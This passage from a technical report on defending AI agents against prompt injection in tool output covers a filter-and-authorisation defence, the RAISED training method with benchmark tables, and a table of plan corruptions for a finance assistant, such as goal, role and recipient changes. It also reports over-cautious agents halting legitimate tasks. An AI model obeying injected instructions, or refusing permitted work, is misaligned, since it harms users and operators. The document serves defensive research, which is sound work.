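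The defence reduced the number of successful attacks against GPT-5.3-Codex from 46 out of 169 to none. In a separate test on 123 harmless tasks, the rules sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. If those nine interruptions were all in different tasks, they affected about 7% of tasks.

This is good evidence that filtering and authorisation can work together on a known set of threats, but not that they will intercept every attack elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven custom rules for the resources in their test, such as wallet credentials, and tested the defence with only one model. They warn against treating the result as general protection. The attackers didn't adapt their attempts to the rules, and a call sent for review counts as intercepted even though a tired reviewer might approve it. The custom rules also didn't cover many of the tools in the harmless tasks, so an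 operator with more sensitive tools could see more interruptions.

The combined result doesn't show how much the filter contributed. An operator can measure that by running the same attacks against each layer alone.

### Why an agent can't ignore every instruction it reads

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAISED* that some instructions in tool output are necessary for the user's task. This is their objection to a simpler proposal, in which the agent treats tool output as information and ignores any instructions in it. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to change a password, and a tool returns a message that a verification code is needed. The original model finds the code with its other tools and finishes the job. A model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code, even though the user had told it to complete the task without help.

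Dhouib and colleagues suggest that the usual training causes this behaviour. It repeatedly penalises a model for following injected instructions in tool output, but gives it much less practice at following legitimate ones. Their October 2026 method, also called RAISED, tries to correct the imbalance. A frozen copy of the model creates tasks that depend on guidance from tools, solves them and writes injections for the tool results. A second copy then trains on versions of each task with and without the injections. At each token, training minimises

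D(q ‖ p),

where *q* is the original model's probabilities for the next token without an injection, *p* is the new model's probabilities, and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between them. It is zero when they are identical. The legitimate guidance appears in both versions, so the model can't reduce the difference by ignoring everything a tool returns.

The table gives results for the open model Gemma-4-12B. SecAlign++ is a later version of the SecAlign training method.

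| Defence | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 84.5% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

On AgentDyn, where every task includes a helpful instruction, SecAlign++ completed 16 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended model, while the drop for RAISED was less than two points. These results support the objection to ignoring all instructions. Using a classifier can also reduce task completion during attacks, an effect that tests on harmless tasks don't measure. When AgentDojo's tool results contained attacks, the agent completed 64.0% of the users' tasks without Prompt Guard 2 and 42.9% with it.

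The attacks used to test RAISED were fixed in advance, so the low attack success rates may not hold against an attacker who adapts. The method also requires access to a model's weights. A model trained this way could still follow the forged ledger note, which looks like useful guidance.

### Matching checks to kinds of plan corruption

The table applies these checks to the finance assistant. Its last row covers an injection that changes only one tool call in the plan.

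| What the injection changes | Checks that can stop it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, so that the assistant assembles a file for an outside auditor | A plan fixed from the user's request; an audit of each call or of the whole run against that request; a rule on recipients for the final email | A goal that arrives in pasted text or a tool description, or one close to what the user wanted |
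| The order of steps, so that the report goes out before the assistant checks the totals | A plan fixed in advance; a rule that holds the email until the check has succeeded | A plan that had the wrong order from the start, unless there is a separate rule about order |
| A fact, such as which ledger is current | A policy that accepts the ledger's status only from the finance department; integrity labels; comparison of the report with known figures | A false entry in a source that the policy trusts |
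| The assumed role, so that the assistant acts as the report's approver | Permissions that the operator sets outside the model; an audit against the system prompt; correct role labels for each message | Harmful actions within the permissions the assistant already has |
| One argument, such as the recipient's address | Comparison with the company directory; a policy on where the value may come from | A value that has to come from an untrusted document, such as a new supplier's account number |
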